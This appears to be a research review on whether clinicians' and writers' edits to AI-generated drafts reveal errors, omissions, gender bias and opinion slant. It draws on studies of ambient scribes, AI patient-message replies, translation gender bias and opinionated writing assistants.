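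*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the error adequately in each faulty reply. Seven to nine physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent the reply unedited, so the edit distance was zero. By subtraction, at least four others edited each faulty reply but did not fix the error. An edit distance above zero therefore does not prove that the editor found the serious error in a draft that contained one.

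Ninety percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent that they were safe to use. That trust may have made them read less carefully, but the simulation had no comparison group of less trusting physicians. They might also have double-checked their replies if the patients had been real.

Human review has worked much better elsewhere. *For the record*, a review article on voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition errors often put an out-of-place word in a sentence, and a clinician who remembers what was said can recognize it. The article also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

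### An invented procedure in a discharge note

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) checked AI drafts for naturally occurring errors. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul first wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The researchers then audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invented statement.

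The invented statement described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This is a much better result than in the experiments with planted errors, but it comes from a single statement. The physicians had also written their own notes on the case earlier in the same session or day, so they were more likely to know which procedures had taken place than a doctor new to the record.

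The omissions are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues looked for the missing items in the notes that the physicians had written by hand, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same items. They infer that the items were unimportant, which may be right. But if any of the items had mattered, the physicians would have been a poor safeguard, because a physician who doesn't think to include something is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it.

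Three other emergency physicians rated the handwritten notes, the unedited drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. Editing raised the score for conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23 but slightly lowered the scores for completeness, from 4.34 to 4.23, and correctness, from 4.45 to 4.38. The raters saw each unedited draft six times, once for each physician, so they may have come to recognize it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still rated more concise, but the other differences were no longer significant.

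The physicians' edits thus made the notes shorter but not measurably more correct. The drafts contained few errors, so there was little room for improvement. Removing the invented splint was probably the most important edit in the experiment, but it would hardly affect average correctness over 50 cases. It would also hardly affect average editing effort, because it was one deleted phrase among hundreds of changes made for brevity.

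### Fewer edits and more false statements

A small edit count can be mistaken for a sign of quality when the finished text contains more false statements. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. Ten resident physicians edited both versions without knowing who or what had written them. They had 10 minutes to read each patient's record and 3 minutes to make each summary complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (false or invented statements).

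| Average per summary | AI-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters changed | 617 | 782 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |

Small and colleagues conclude that the AI-written summaries were of higher quality, since they needed less editing to approach the standard. A score for how far the edits changed a summary's meaning supported the same conclusion. Eight senior physicians compared the edited versions, again without knowing their origin, and found no significant difference in overall quality. If two drafts end up equally good and one of them took less work, that draft was probably better at the start.

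The edited versions were equal overall, but the senior physicians considered the AI versions more complete and the physicians' versions freer of false statements. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons. On false statements, they saw no difference in 129 comparisons, favored the physician's version in 52 and favored the AI version in 19. So the AI summaries, which the residents edited less, were left with more false statements.

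The type of repair helps explain how both results can be true. The residents added 82 percent more characters to the physicians' summaries, probably because these more often lacked part of the patient's story. Adding a missing account of a treatment takes much more typing than correcting a false date. A complete summary with a few false details therefore tends to need less editing than an accurate one with gaps, even if the false details are more dangerous.

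The percentages also exaggerate the difference in work. Small and colleagues divided the number of changed characters by the length of the longer version, and the AI summaries were longer, so the same number of changes produced a smaller percentage. The difference in the number of changed characters was not statistically significant. The three-minute limit may have narrowed that difference further, since residents had to stop when time ran out, even if the summary was unfinished.

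The experiment can't show why more false statements remained in the AI versions. Nobody rated the summaries before the residents edited them, so the AI drafts may have contained more false statements, or the residents may have missed a larger share of them. Small and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as one possible cause. The residents did not know which summaries came from the AI, though they may have recognized its style.

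It is also unclear how serious the remaining statements were. Of the 52 comparisons that favoured the physician's version, 43 favoured it only slightly, and the senior physicians attributed many of the problems to awkward language and events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues did not assess whether any of the statements could have harmed a patient. They acknowledge that more errors may have got through because the time for reading and editing was short.

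Part of the problem was that the summaries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models released in 2023, which could not read a whole hospital record at once. The software had to summarize individual notes and then summarize the summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Newer models can read much longer records. The hospital has since worked with the software's maker to add citations to the drafts, so a physician can check a statement against the note it came from.

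## Bias, slant and other value-laden errors

An editor can often check a dose or a negation against the original text or a patient's record. A stereotype or a slanted opinion may not contradict either source, and the editor may even agree with it. Editing effort reflects such faults only if users notice them and consider them faults.

### Correcting gender in translations

A translator putting "I am a friend" into Spanish has to choose between *amigo* and *amiga*, even if nothing in the English shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Translation systems tend to choose the masculine. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) studied how much extra work this makes for women by having 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students correct Google Translate's output.

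Participants corrected the same machine translations of each 250-sentence set into two versions, one in which the people mentioned were women and one in which they were men. Each participant worked equally on both versions but never on the same sentence twice. The sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks. Times are in hours and minutes for the whole set.

| Sentences | Time, feminine / masculine | HTER, feminine / masculine | Sentences edited, feminine / masculine |
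|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies with clear gender, Italian | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2% / 5.2% | 142 / 83 |
| Ambiguous talks, Italian | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1% / 3.2% | 226 / 58 |
| Ambiguous biographies, Italian | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5% / 5.5% | 243 / 70 |
| Ambiguous biographies, Spanish | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9% / 5.8% | 242 / 93 |
| Ambiguous biographies, German | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6% / 2.5% | 228 / 40 |
| Ambiguous biographies, Italian, students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2% / 1.8% | 242 / 38 |

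The feminine versions took 36.3 percent more time and 58.3 percent more editing even when the English made the person's gender clear. Savoldi and colleagues write that professionals needed around four times the effort for the feminine versions of the ambiguous biographies in Italian, but their detailed results show 2.8 times the time and 3.0 times the editing. The gap was more than fourfold for the German translators and for the students.

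The extra work came from making more corrections, not harder ones. The recorded time covers only edited sentences, since unedited ones counted as zero. Dividing that time by the number of edited sentences gives 39 seconds per feminine correction of the ambiguous Italian biographies and 49 seconds per masculine one. The other sets show the same pattern. Including time spent reading sentences that needed no change would have narrowed the gap in total time.

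These results are good evidence that edits can reflect a value-laden error, but the participants knew what to look for. Their instructions gave the gender of the people in each text and asked them to make sure the translation matched it, and otherwise to fix only essential problems. The study therefore measures the effort of correcting a wrong gender, but provides little evidence of how likely people are to notice one unprompted. Savoldi and colleagues chose professionals to stand in for ordinary users partly because ordinary users might overlook gendered words.

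The students' edits show how strongly instructions can determine what people change. The students changed almost nothing except gendered words and made little attempt to improve the translations' accuracy. Their HTER was lower than the professionals' for both versions, although both groups edited the same drafts.

The amount of editing also depended on grammar. In the ambiguous biographies, the gap between the feminine and masculine versions was 11 percentage points of HTER, or about two words in a sentence of 17. In the talks, it was about one word in a sentence of 24. The biographies had more words that had to agree with the person's gender. In English, correcting the same assumption might mean changing one pronoun.

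Researchers usually measure gender bias in translation without involving users. They compare the machine's output with a feminine and a masculine reference translation and calculate the difference between the two BLEU scores, which reflect shared word sequences. Across sentences, this difference correlated at only −0.19 with the gap in HTER and −0.18 with the gap in time per word. The correlations should be negative, because a higher BLEU score is better, but they are so weak that the metric accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in either gap. The gaps in HTER and time correlated with each other at 0.54.

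The weak correlations show that a standard bias score is a poor guide to how much work a woman would have to do to correct a given sentence. Nobody rated the harm, so the correlations can't show which measure reflects it better. The study also tested only one translation system, which leaves open whether the metrics would rank several systems in the same order.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated who would pay for the extra work. Under a common pricing scheme based on HTER, correcting a translation of about 5,600 words into Italian would cost a woman €202.63 and a man €177.30. If the translator charged a fixed rate per word, both customers would pay €177.30, and the translator would do the extra work unpaid.

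### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Most people who write with AI aren't told to look for bias. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

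The assistant suggested how to continue the text whenever a writer paused. The researchers recorded how much suggested text writers accepted instead of how much they edited, because the writers weren't correcting a finished draft. But a slanted sentence stays in the text whether a writer accepts it unchanged or leaves it in a draft, and an edit count would be zero in both cases.

Five hundred other people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Writers with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterward, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

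Few writers noticed the assistant's slant. Among those who shared its views, 10 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. Writers who disagreed also accepted fewer suggestions, so acceptance rates reflected some of the slant, but mainly for writers who already held the opposing view.

Haste explains part of the effect on the posts. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant's opinion more closely than those who took four to six minutes, although the slower writers' posts also shifted significantly. The survey results are harder to interpret because Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their views before the writing task, so they could only compare groups, not measure how any individual's opinion changed.

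A later study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others filled that gap. It had two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in schools, and suggestions in favor of testing moved their views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Views shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions.

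In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking, weeks before they wrote about these topics. The views of people who used the assistant moved toward its position, while the control group's views did not change. Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and denied that it had influenced them. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

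### How a change of opinion reduces edits

If a draft changes the user's mind, the user has less reason to correct it. Suppose a user's view is at 3 on a five-point scale, the draft reflects a view at 5, and the user makes ten edits for each point of difference. The user would then make 20 edits. If reading the draft moves the user's view to 3.5, they would make only 15, a quarter fewer, although the draft is just as slanted.

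The half-point shift is close to the one Dolan reports, but the rest of the example is invented. None of these experiments measured how many edits people would have made if their views had stayed the same. But if opinion shifts reduce edits, a more persuasive assistant will appear better aligned than a less persuasive one with the same slant.

A smaller gap can be accurate. Someone may change their mind because a draft contains a good argument they hadn't considered, and a fully informed version of that person might accept the draft too. But new information does not seem to explain the whole effect. In the first experiment Dolan describes, another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views changed less than those of people who saw the suggestions while they wrote.

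### Rewording that keeps the slant

Even users who edit AI text heavily may leave its slant unchanged. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, showing them a replay of their session. Many had shortened the suggestions or reworded them to sound more like themselves. One described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently."

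Another participant deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. That edit changed the opinion expressed, but it is the same size as replacing "however" with "but", which doesn't affect the opinion.

Slant can also come from the choice of topics, so there may be no wrong sentence to correct. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Bhat and colleagues then analyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, while those with the favorable assistant wrote more about global connections. To correct this kind of slant, a writer has to think of what the draft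 leaves out and add it.

The participants felt in control because they could always change the text later. Some grew to trust the assistant so much that they accepted suggestions without reading them to the end. A log of those sessions would show a rising acceptance rate, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the suggestions.

In the largest of these studies, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the writer's bullet points, full text or rating of the proposal. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

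Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. Yet 10,017 readers, who rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them, judged the writers differently from the AI versions than from the writers' own. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. These figures leave out the AI paragraphs that writers liked less than their own.

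The distortion was larger when the model had less information from the writer. Averaged over 20 traits, ratings shifted by 10.5 points when the model received only the writer's level of agreement with the proposal, and by 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's own paragraph. But writers edited fewer than 30 percent of paragraphs whatever the model had received. If edits closely tracked this kind of distortion, writers should have edited far more of the paragraphs based only on their level of agreement.

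It is debatable how much of the distortion was a fault. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of these they said it reflected their opinion better. A person who struggles to put a strong opinion into words may seem more extreme with AI because the text finally expresses what they think. But the writers disliked the idea of AI making their stance seem more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 on average, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer.

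In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not increase editing, which suggests that writers did not leave the distortion in simply because they were unaware of it. In another follow-up, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues had the model produce several paragraphs and selected the one they predicted would best preserve the writer's stance. This roughly halved the increase in extremeness, from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph also fell, from 58.9 to 48.8 percent, probably because the less extreme paragraphs also seemed less clear and confident.

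Professional or personal stakes might make people edit more carefully than paid volunteers do. AI sometimes pushes writing toward neutrality rather than the extremes. In an experiment by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026), extensive use of LLMs led to nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side on the question. Heavy users were more likely to say the writing was not in their voice, so some noticed a fault they had not edited out.

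### Suggestions that favor one culture

An assistant can also impose the habits and references of one culture on writers from another. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indian and 58 American participants wrote about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half received suggestions from GPT-4o, which tended to propose Western foods and festivals unless the writer had already mentioned something Indian.

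Writers accepted 12.3 percent of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. The Indian participants relied on the suggestions more than the Americans did, and their essays moved toward Western styles. If we judged the assistant by how much suggested text people kept, it would seem better suited to the Indian writers, although its defaults were further from their culture. Most of them did not speak English as a first language, so they may have valued the help with phrasing, but a count of retained characters doesn't distinguish good grammar from a misplaced cultural reference.

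The researchers recorded whether writers changed any accepted suggestion, but not how many. They reasoned that one early correction could make all the later suggestions more relevant. A writer who replaces "sushi" with "biryani" in the first line changes one word but may prevent a paragraph about the wrong food.

Users' reliance on AI text can change with what they believe about the assistant. In a follow-up study, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave 149 Indian and American participants similar writing tasks. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. Seeing the chart reduced the share of AI text in the final essays by an average of 20 percent.

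The chart led writers to use less of the AI's text and write more themselves because it changed how they thought of the assistant. They were not simply removing text that expressed the values on the chart, since most of the suggestions were neutral with respect to those values. This makes the result hard to compare with the failed warnings in the political experiments. The study does not show that the chart helped writers find and correct slanted passages.

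### Whose standard counts

The user can also introduce slant. Suppose an assistant drafts a job advertisement that refers to the future engineer as "they", and a manager changes this to "he" in four places. If the assistant had written "he" throughout, the manager would have made none of these four edits. A system trained on this manager's edits would learn to write the biased version.

It may be impossible to tell from the edits alone whether a user is removing a bias or adding one. In Savoldi and colleagues' ambiguous sentences, changing a masculine noun to a feminine one was a correction because the instructions specified that the person was a woman. Someone who made the same change because they assumed that all nurses are women would leave an identical record. Telling these edits apart requires facts about the person described, which an edit log does not contain.

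Defining misalignment by what a fully informed user would accept settles some of these cases. If the manager writes "he" out of habit and would stop after learning that it discourages women from applying, the original draft was aligned and the edits made it worse. But a manager who knows this may still prefer "he". In that case, the editing effort correctly indicates that the draft was misaligned with the manager's wishes, even though the edited advertisement may break the employer's rules on equal treatment.

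The answer is different under an independent standard such as MQM, where evaluators judge errors against the text's specifications. If an employer specifies gender-neutral language, each "he" counts as an error, whatever the manager prefers. The guidelines for post-editors work similarly when they require them to remove offensive content.

Independent standards also matter because slanted text affects readers who never get to edit it, and writers' edits don't measure that effect. Röttger and colleagues showed political paragraphs to another 7,996 readers and measured how much their opinions changed. The AI paragraphs were 2.9 points more persuasive than the writers' own on a 100-point scale where AI had most distorted the impression of the writer, but no more persuasive where it had distorted that impression little.

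User reports, like edits, capture only the bias that users notice. Clinicians reported bias in only 1.1 percent of AI-drafted notes, which could mean that the notes contained little bias or that the clinicians did not recognize it. Someone would have to examine the notes for bias directly to find out which.

Such checks are feasible for political slant. When two of Jakesch and colleagues' judges labeled the same sentence, they agreed 84 percent of the time on whether it called social media good, bad, both or neither. But their labels show only which side a sentence takes, and whether that is a fault depends on the text's purpose. Readers expect a campaign letter to argue for one side and a committee briefing to cover both.

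## What clinicians' edits to AI drafts show

Hospitals now collect edits to AI drafts on a large scale. Many clinicians use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note for the clinician to correct and sign. Some also receive AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. In both cases, the hospital can compare the draft with the version the clinician approved. At least one hospital system has also asked its physicians how much harm the errors in the drafts could cause.

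### How much of a note physicians change

At UC Davis Health, 31 physicians used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians checked 356 of these drafts for misreported information, omissions, invented statements and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. Most studies of editing lack such a direct rating of severity.

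The physicians reported no concerns about 68 percent of the drafts. In 19 drafts (5.3 percent), they found at least one error rated 4 or 5, meaning it risked serious harm. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained such an error.

The scribe's vendor measured the editing separately. It divided the number of added, deleted and substituted words by the length of the final note, much as HTER does. Half of the notes had 9.0 percent or less of their words changed, and 14.9 percent of the notes were not edited. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

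The vendor could supply figures for only 960 individual notes, and nobody matched them to the severity ratings, so there is no way to tell whether drafts with serious errors were edited more than the others. Overall, physicians edited 85 percent of the notes in one sample and reported errors in 32 percent of the drafts in the other. If the samples were alike, physicians edited at least 53 percent of notes without having an error to report. Some of those edits may have been improvements, since the rating form did not ask about wordiness, layout or style.

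Some of the serious errors that Taylor and colleagues describe would take only a few words to correct. One draft wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the physician gave this error the highest severity rating. Another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, which received a 4. A draft that left out the risks and benefits of a supplement received only a 1, although adding that discussion could take several sentences. But some serious errors were also omissions, such as a missing CT scan, so severe errors do not always have short corrections.

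The table compares ratings with editing in the four specialties that had both. A quality score of 4 means the physician reported no errors with severity above 0.

| Specialty | Drafts rated | Median score | Lowest score | Notes with edit data | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 182 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 364 | 9.5% |
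| Ear, nose and throat | 26 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 21 | 34.4% |
| Pediatrics | 18 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4 | 22.4% |

Ear, nose and throat physicians changed about four times as much of their notes as family physicians did, yet they gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score. Family practice and internal medicine had the worst individual drafts and the least editing. Pediatrics had more editing and a lower median score, which fits the view that worse drafts get more editing, but its edit data come from four notes.

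Only three ear, nose and throat physicians took part, so their personal habits could explain the heavy editing. They may have shortened the drafts, which counts heavily in the vendor's formula. If a physician cuts a 300-word draft to 200 words and changes nothing else, the 100 deletions come to 50 percent of the final note. The three physicians may also have been lenient raters, or have rated different notes from the 21 with edit data. The results suggest that heavy editing can occur without serious errors, but the sample is too small to prove it.

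Taylor and colleagues treat the edit percentage as a secondary sign of note quality and also propose monitoring it for changes in how carefully physicians review their notes. These uses can conflict, because a rise in unedited notes could mean better drafts or less careful review. A hospital would need new severity ratings to tell which had happened.

Clinicians report that they do not correct everything. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners, of whom 141 used an ambient scribe. Among these users, 57 percent said they corrected errors often or almost always. Most considered the errors insignificant, minor or moderate, while 14 percent considered them significant to critical. The survey did not include a check of the notes, and early adopters may be more forgiving than other doctors.

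### Editing a colleague's text

Clinicians would make some of their edits to AI drafts even if another clinician had written them. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, had five doctors listen to 57 mock consultations and edit five notes for each. Older language models wrote four of the notes, and the doctor who conducted the consultation wrote the fifth. The editors did not know that a human had written one of the notes.

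The generated notes took an average of 136 seconds each to edit. The doctors' own notes took 97 seconds, or 71 percent as long, although some of that time was spent reading. The editors found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in each doctor's note. A senior clinician checked one of these notes and found nothing wrong with it. The editors had marked conclusions that the consulting doctor had drawn but the patient had not stated.

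Unlike the UC Davis data, these results link the editing of each note to its errors. Editing time had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the number of incorrect statements, 0.78 with the number of omissions and 0.83 with both together. This is some of the best evidence that editing effort reflects errors in clinical text. However, the correlations only concern the number of errors, and the difference between those for omissions and incorrect statements has little to do with harm. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that omissions correlate better because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting or changing a wrong one. The residents' edits in Small and colleagues' experiment followed a similar pattern.

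The correlations may also be somewhat inflated. The editors listed errors by copying passages from the tracked changes, so an error they had not edited was unlikely to be counted. They also disagreed about what was missing, partly because some doctors record everything and others only the most important facts. Their agreement on the number of omissions was 0.37, where 1 is complete agreement.

Disagreement between clinicians is even more visible in replies to patients. Seegmiller and colleagues, at Dartmouth College, used their judge model to estimate how much editing a draft would save a clinician compared with starting from nothing. Drafts from the two best models would save 25 to 26 percent. They also had three clinicians reply to the same 40 messages and treated each reply as a draft for the others. A colleague's reply would save only 24 percent.

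By this measure, an experienced clinician is about as misaligned with a colleague as the best AI models are. Most of the estimated editing must therefore reflect differences in judgment, detail and style that also exist between competent professionals. The clinicians agreed more on which topics a reply should cover (0.62 out of 1) than on its specific content (0.24). But they hardly agreed on when to include a backup plan, such as whom to call if symptoms worsen. Some thought such plans burdened patients more than they helped.

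The drafts also had faults. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in 2 percent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that takes one short sentence but might change her whole treatment.

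None of these figures come from clinicians editing drafts, because the hospital was not using the models for live messages. Dartmouth reports that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply, but the researchers have not yet measured editing time. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, suspects that a draft may take more time than it saves if 75 percent of it needs editing. He guesses that the share must fall below 30 percent to bring a substantial benefit. The best models would save about a quarter of the edits, leaving roughly three-quarters.

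### Reading time and writing time

Other hospitals have timed clinicians answering real messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 52 physicians at UC San Diego who volunteered to receive AI drafts. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, got the drafts immediately, and the rest got them three weeks later. A further comparison group of 70 colleagues had no drafts. The records system logged when a physician opened a message, started a reply and sent the reply.

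AI drafts increased the time physicians took to start a reply by 21.8 percent. The physicians had to read the draft as well as the patient's message before deciding whether to use the draft. They spent 5.9 percent less time writing the reply, a difference that could easily be chance, and their replies were 17.9 percent longer.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* also reports that clinicians spent less time writing and more time reading. It groups replies by how much of the draft the clinician kept. Times are in seconds, and because they are medians, the first two columns do not add up to the third.

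| How the clinician replied | Before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft, kept less than 10% | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started from the draft, kept more than 10% | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who kept part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank page, but they took 19 seconds longer to begin. The total times did not differ significantly. Clinicians who kept almost none of the draft read it for about as long as those who kept more, then spent longer writing. Clinicians chose which messages to answer with the drafts, so the comparison isn't a fair test of them. It does show why counting the words a clinician kept would overstate the time saved.

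Many drafts leave no record of editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare workers in a New York hospital system used 19.4 percent of the drafts they received. The software drafted a reply to every message, but 80 percent of messages never received a reply. Clinicians may have read these drafts and gained nothing from them, but a draft can't be compared with a reply that was never sent. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* still credits the tool with improving response times by 7 percent.

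*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt that drafts reduced their burden. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one trial in which drafts did not change the time clinicians spent reading or writing, but the clinicians' ratings of their task load and work exhaustion fell significantly. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from nothing, even if it takes as long. A physician quoted in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) had the opposite worry, that editing a generated note might be quicker than writing one but take more mental effort.

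Clinicians do not reliably use better drafts more often, either. In another trial that Hu and colleagues describe, engineers rewrote the instructions to the model. Clinicians then gave the drafts fewer negative ratings but did not use them more often. Only 2.6 percent of drafts went out with little or no editing.

### What clinicians change

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* provides evidence that clinicians do not mostly reword their drafts, so edit counts reflect more than taste. Eight researchers at UC Irvine classified the edits that 73 clinicians in 33 specialties had made to 200 notes. They divided the edits into 713 units, each made up of the sentences a change affected, and gave each unit every code that applied.

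| What the edit changed | Share of units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump" became "Keppra 500 mg" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Terminology | 11.6% | "pain" became "myalgia" |
| Language style | 7.2% | "due to" became "likely due to" |

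Clinicians also often edited the patient's medical history, social circumstances and personal details. They changed clinical content much more often than terminology or style.

But an edit that changes clinical content does not necessarily correct an error. "One pump" is clearly wrong for an epilepsy drug measured in milligrams. "Cramping" may have been true, and "at night" adds a detail that might or might not matter. The clinician may have learned that detail from the patient's chart, which the scribe could not access. That would make it an ungrounded edit, which Jeong and colleagues found to be common. The UC Irvine researchers did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, and they had no recordings of the visits.

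Jeong and colleagues address this problem by classifying clinical edits by purpose: correcting a fact, adding missing information, condensing the text, making it more specific, or adjusting how confident it sounds. Edits of all five kinds can involve the same drug. Cutting a repeated mention of ibuprofen and removing ibuprofen because the patient is allergic to it are both medication edits, but only the second prevents possible harm.

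The UC Irvine scheme has no code for condensing or reorganizing, although the researchers found both so often that they made them one of the five main themes in their analysis. The scheme counts removing medication information as a medication edit, whatever the reason. If a clinician deletes a repetitive paragraph that mentions a drug, a symptom and a blood test, the deletion can receive three content codes. The 713 units received 1,340 codes, nearly two each. The high figures for clinical content may therefore include a lot of shortening.

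The scheme can also count a change of name as a change of content. Some clinicians replaced "Lexapro" with "escitalopram", the generic name for the same antidepressant. This fits the definition of a medication edit because it changes the drug's name.

The percentages are also limited by the coders' agreement, which was only moderate, at 0.57. They count units, not words, so correcting a dose counts as much as rewriting three sentences about a test. An edit distance would count the rewriting far more. The study therefore shows that clinicians often change medical content, but not what share of the words they change is due to errors.

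### Shortening, translating and hedging

A larger UC Irvine study gives a better idea of how much clinicians shorten AI drafts. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared the drafts and final versions of 71,173 note sections. They wanted to know whether clinicians were translating patients' everyday language into medical terms, such as "high blood pressure" into "hypertension".

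Clinicians seem mainly to have cut both lay and medical terms. Lay terms fell by 28.1 percent and medical terms by 29.1 percent. If clinicians had mainly been translating lay terms into medical ones, medical terms should have become more common. Direct substitutions of a medical term for its lay equivalent accounted for only about 1 percent of the lay terms that disappeared.

That last figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted a substitution only if it matched their dictionary and the medical term had not already appeared in the same section of the draft. The dictionary also produced some odd matches, most often "therapy" to "treatment", which does little to make a note more technical. But neither problem explains why medical terms also became rarer.

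Edit counts are especially hard to interpret when users shorten a draft. A note cut by 28 percent and otherwise unchanged would score 39 percent on the formula used at UC Davis, whatever the cut removed. If the draft was accurate but too long, the user had a legitimate complaint, but it wasn't about patient safety.

Clinicians also differed greatly in how much they cut. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 of them into three groups. Most edited moderately, 28 made very large cuts, and four never changed the number of medical or lay terms in any section. The proportions in each group did not differ significantly between specialties, which suggests that personal habits matter more than specialty. A hospital's average amount of editing could therefore change if a few heavy editors stopped using the scribe.

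Small edits can matter a great deal, particularly when they change how certain a statement sounds. Adding just "likely" or "suspected" to a diagnosis can affect what the next doctor investigates. In one UC Irvine note, a clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles, to a suspected drug reaction after a test came back negative.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, used a list of 536 hedging terms to look for changes in hedging across 62,811 note sections. They focused on sentences that clinicians had partly rewritten. Clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms from these sentences and added 10,381. The text became less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely".

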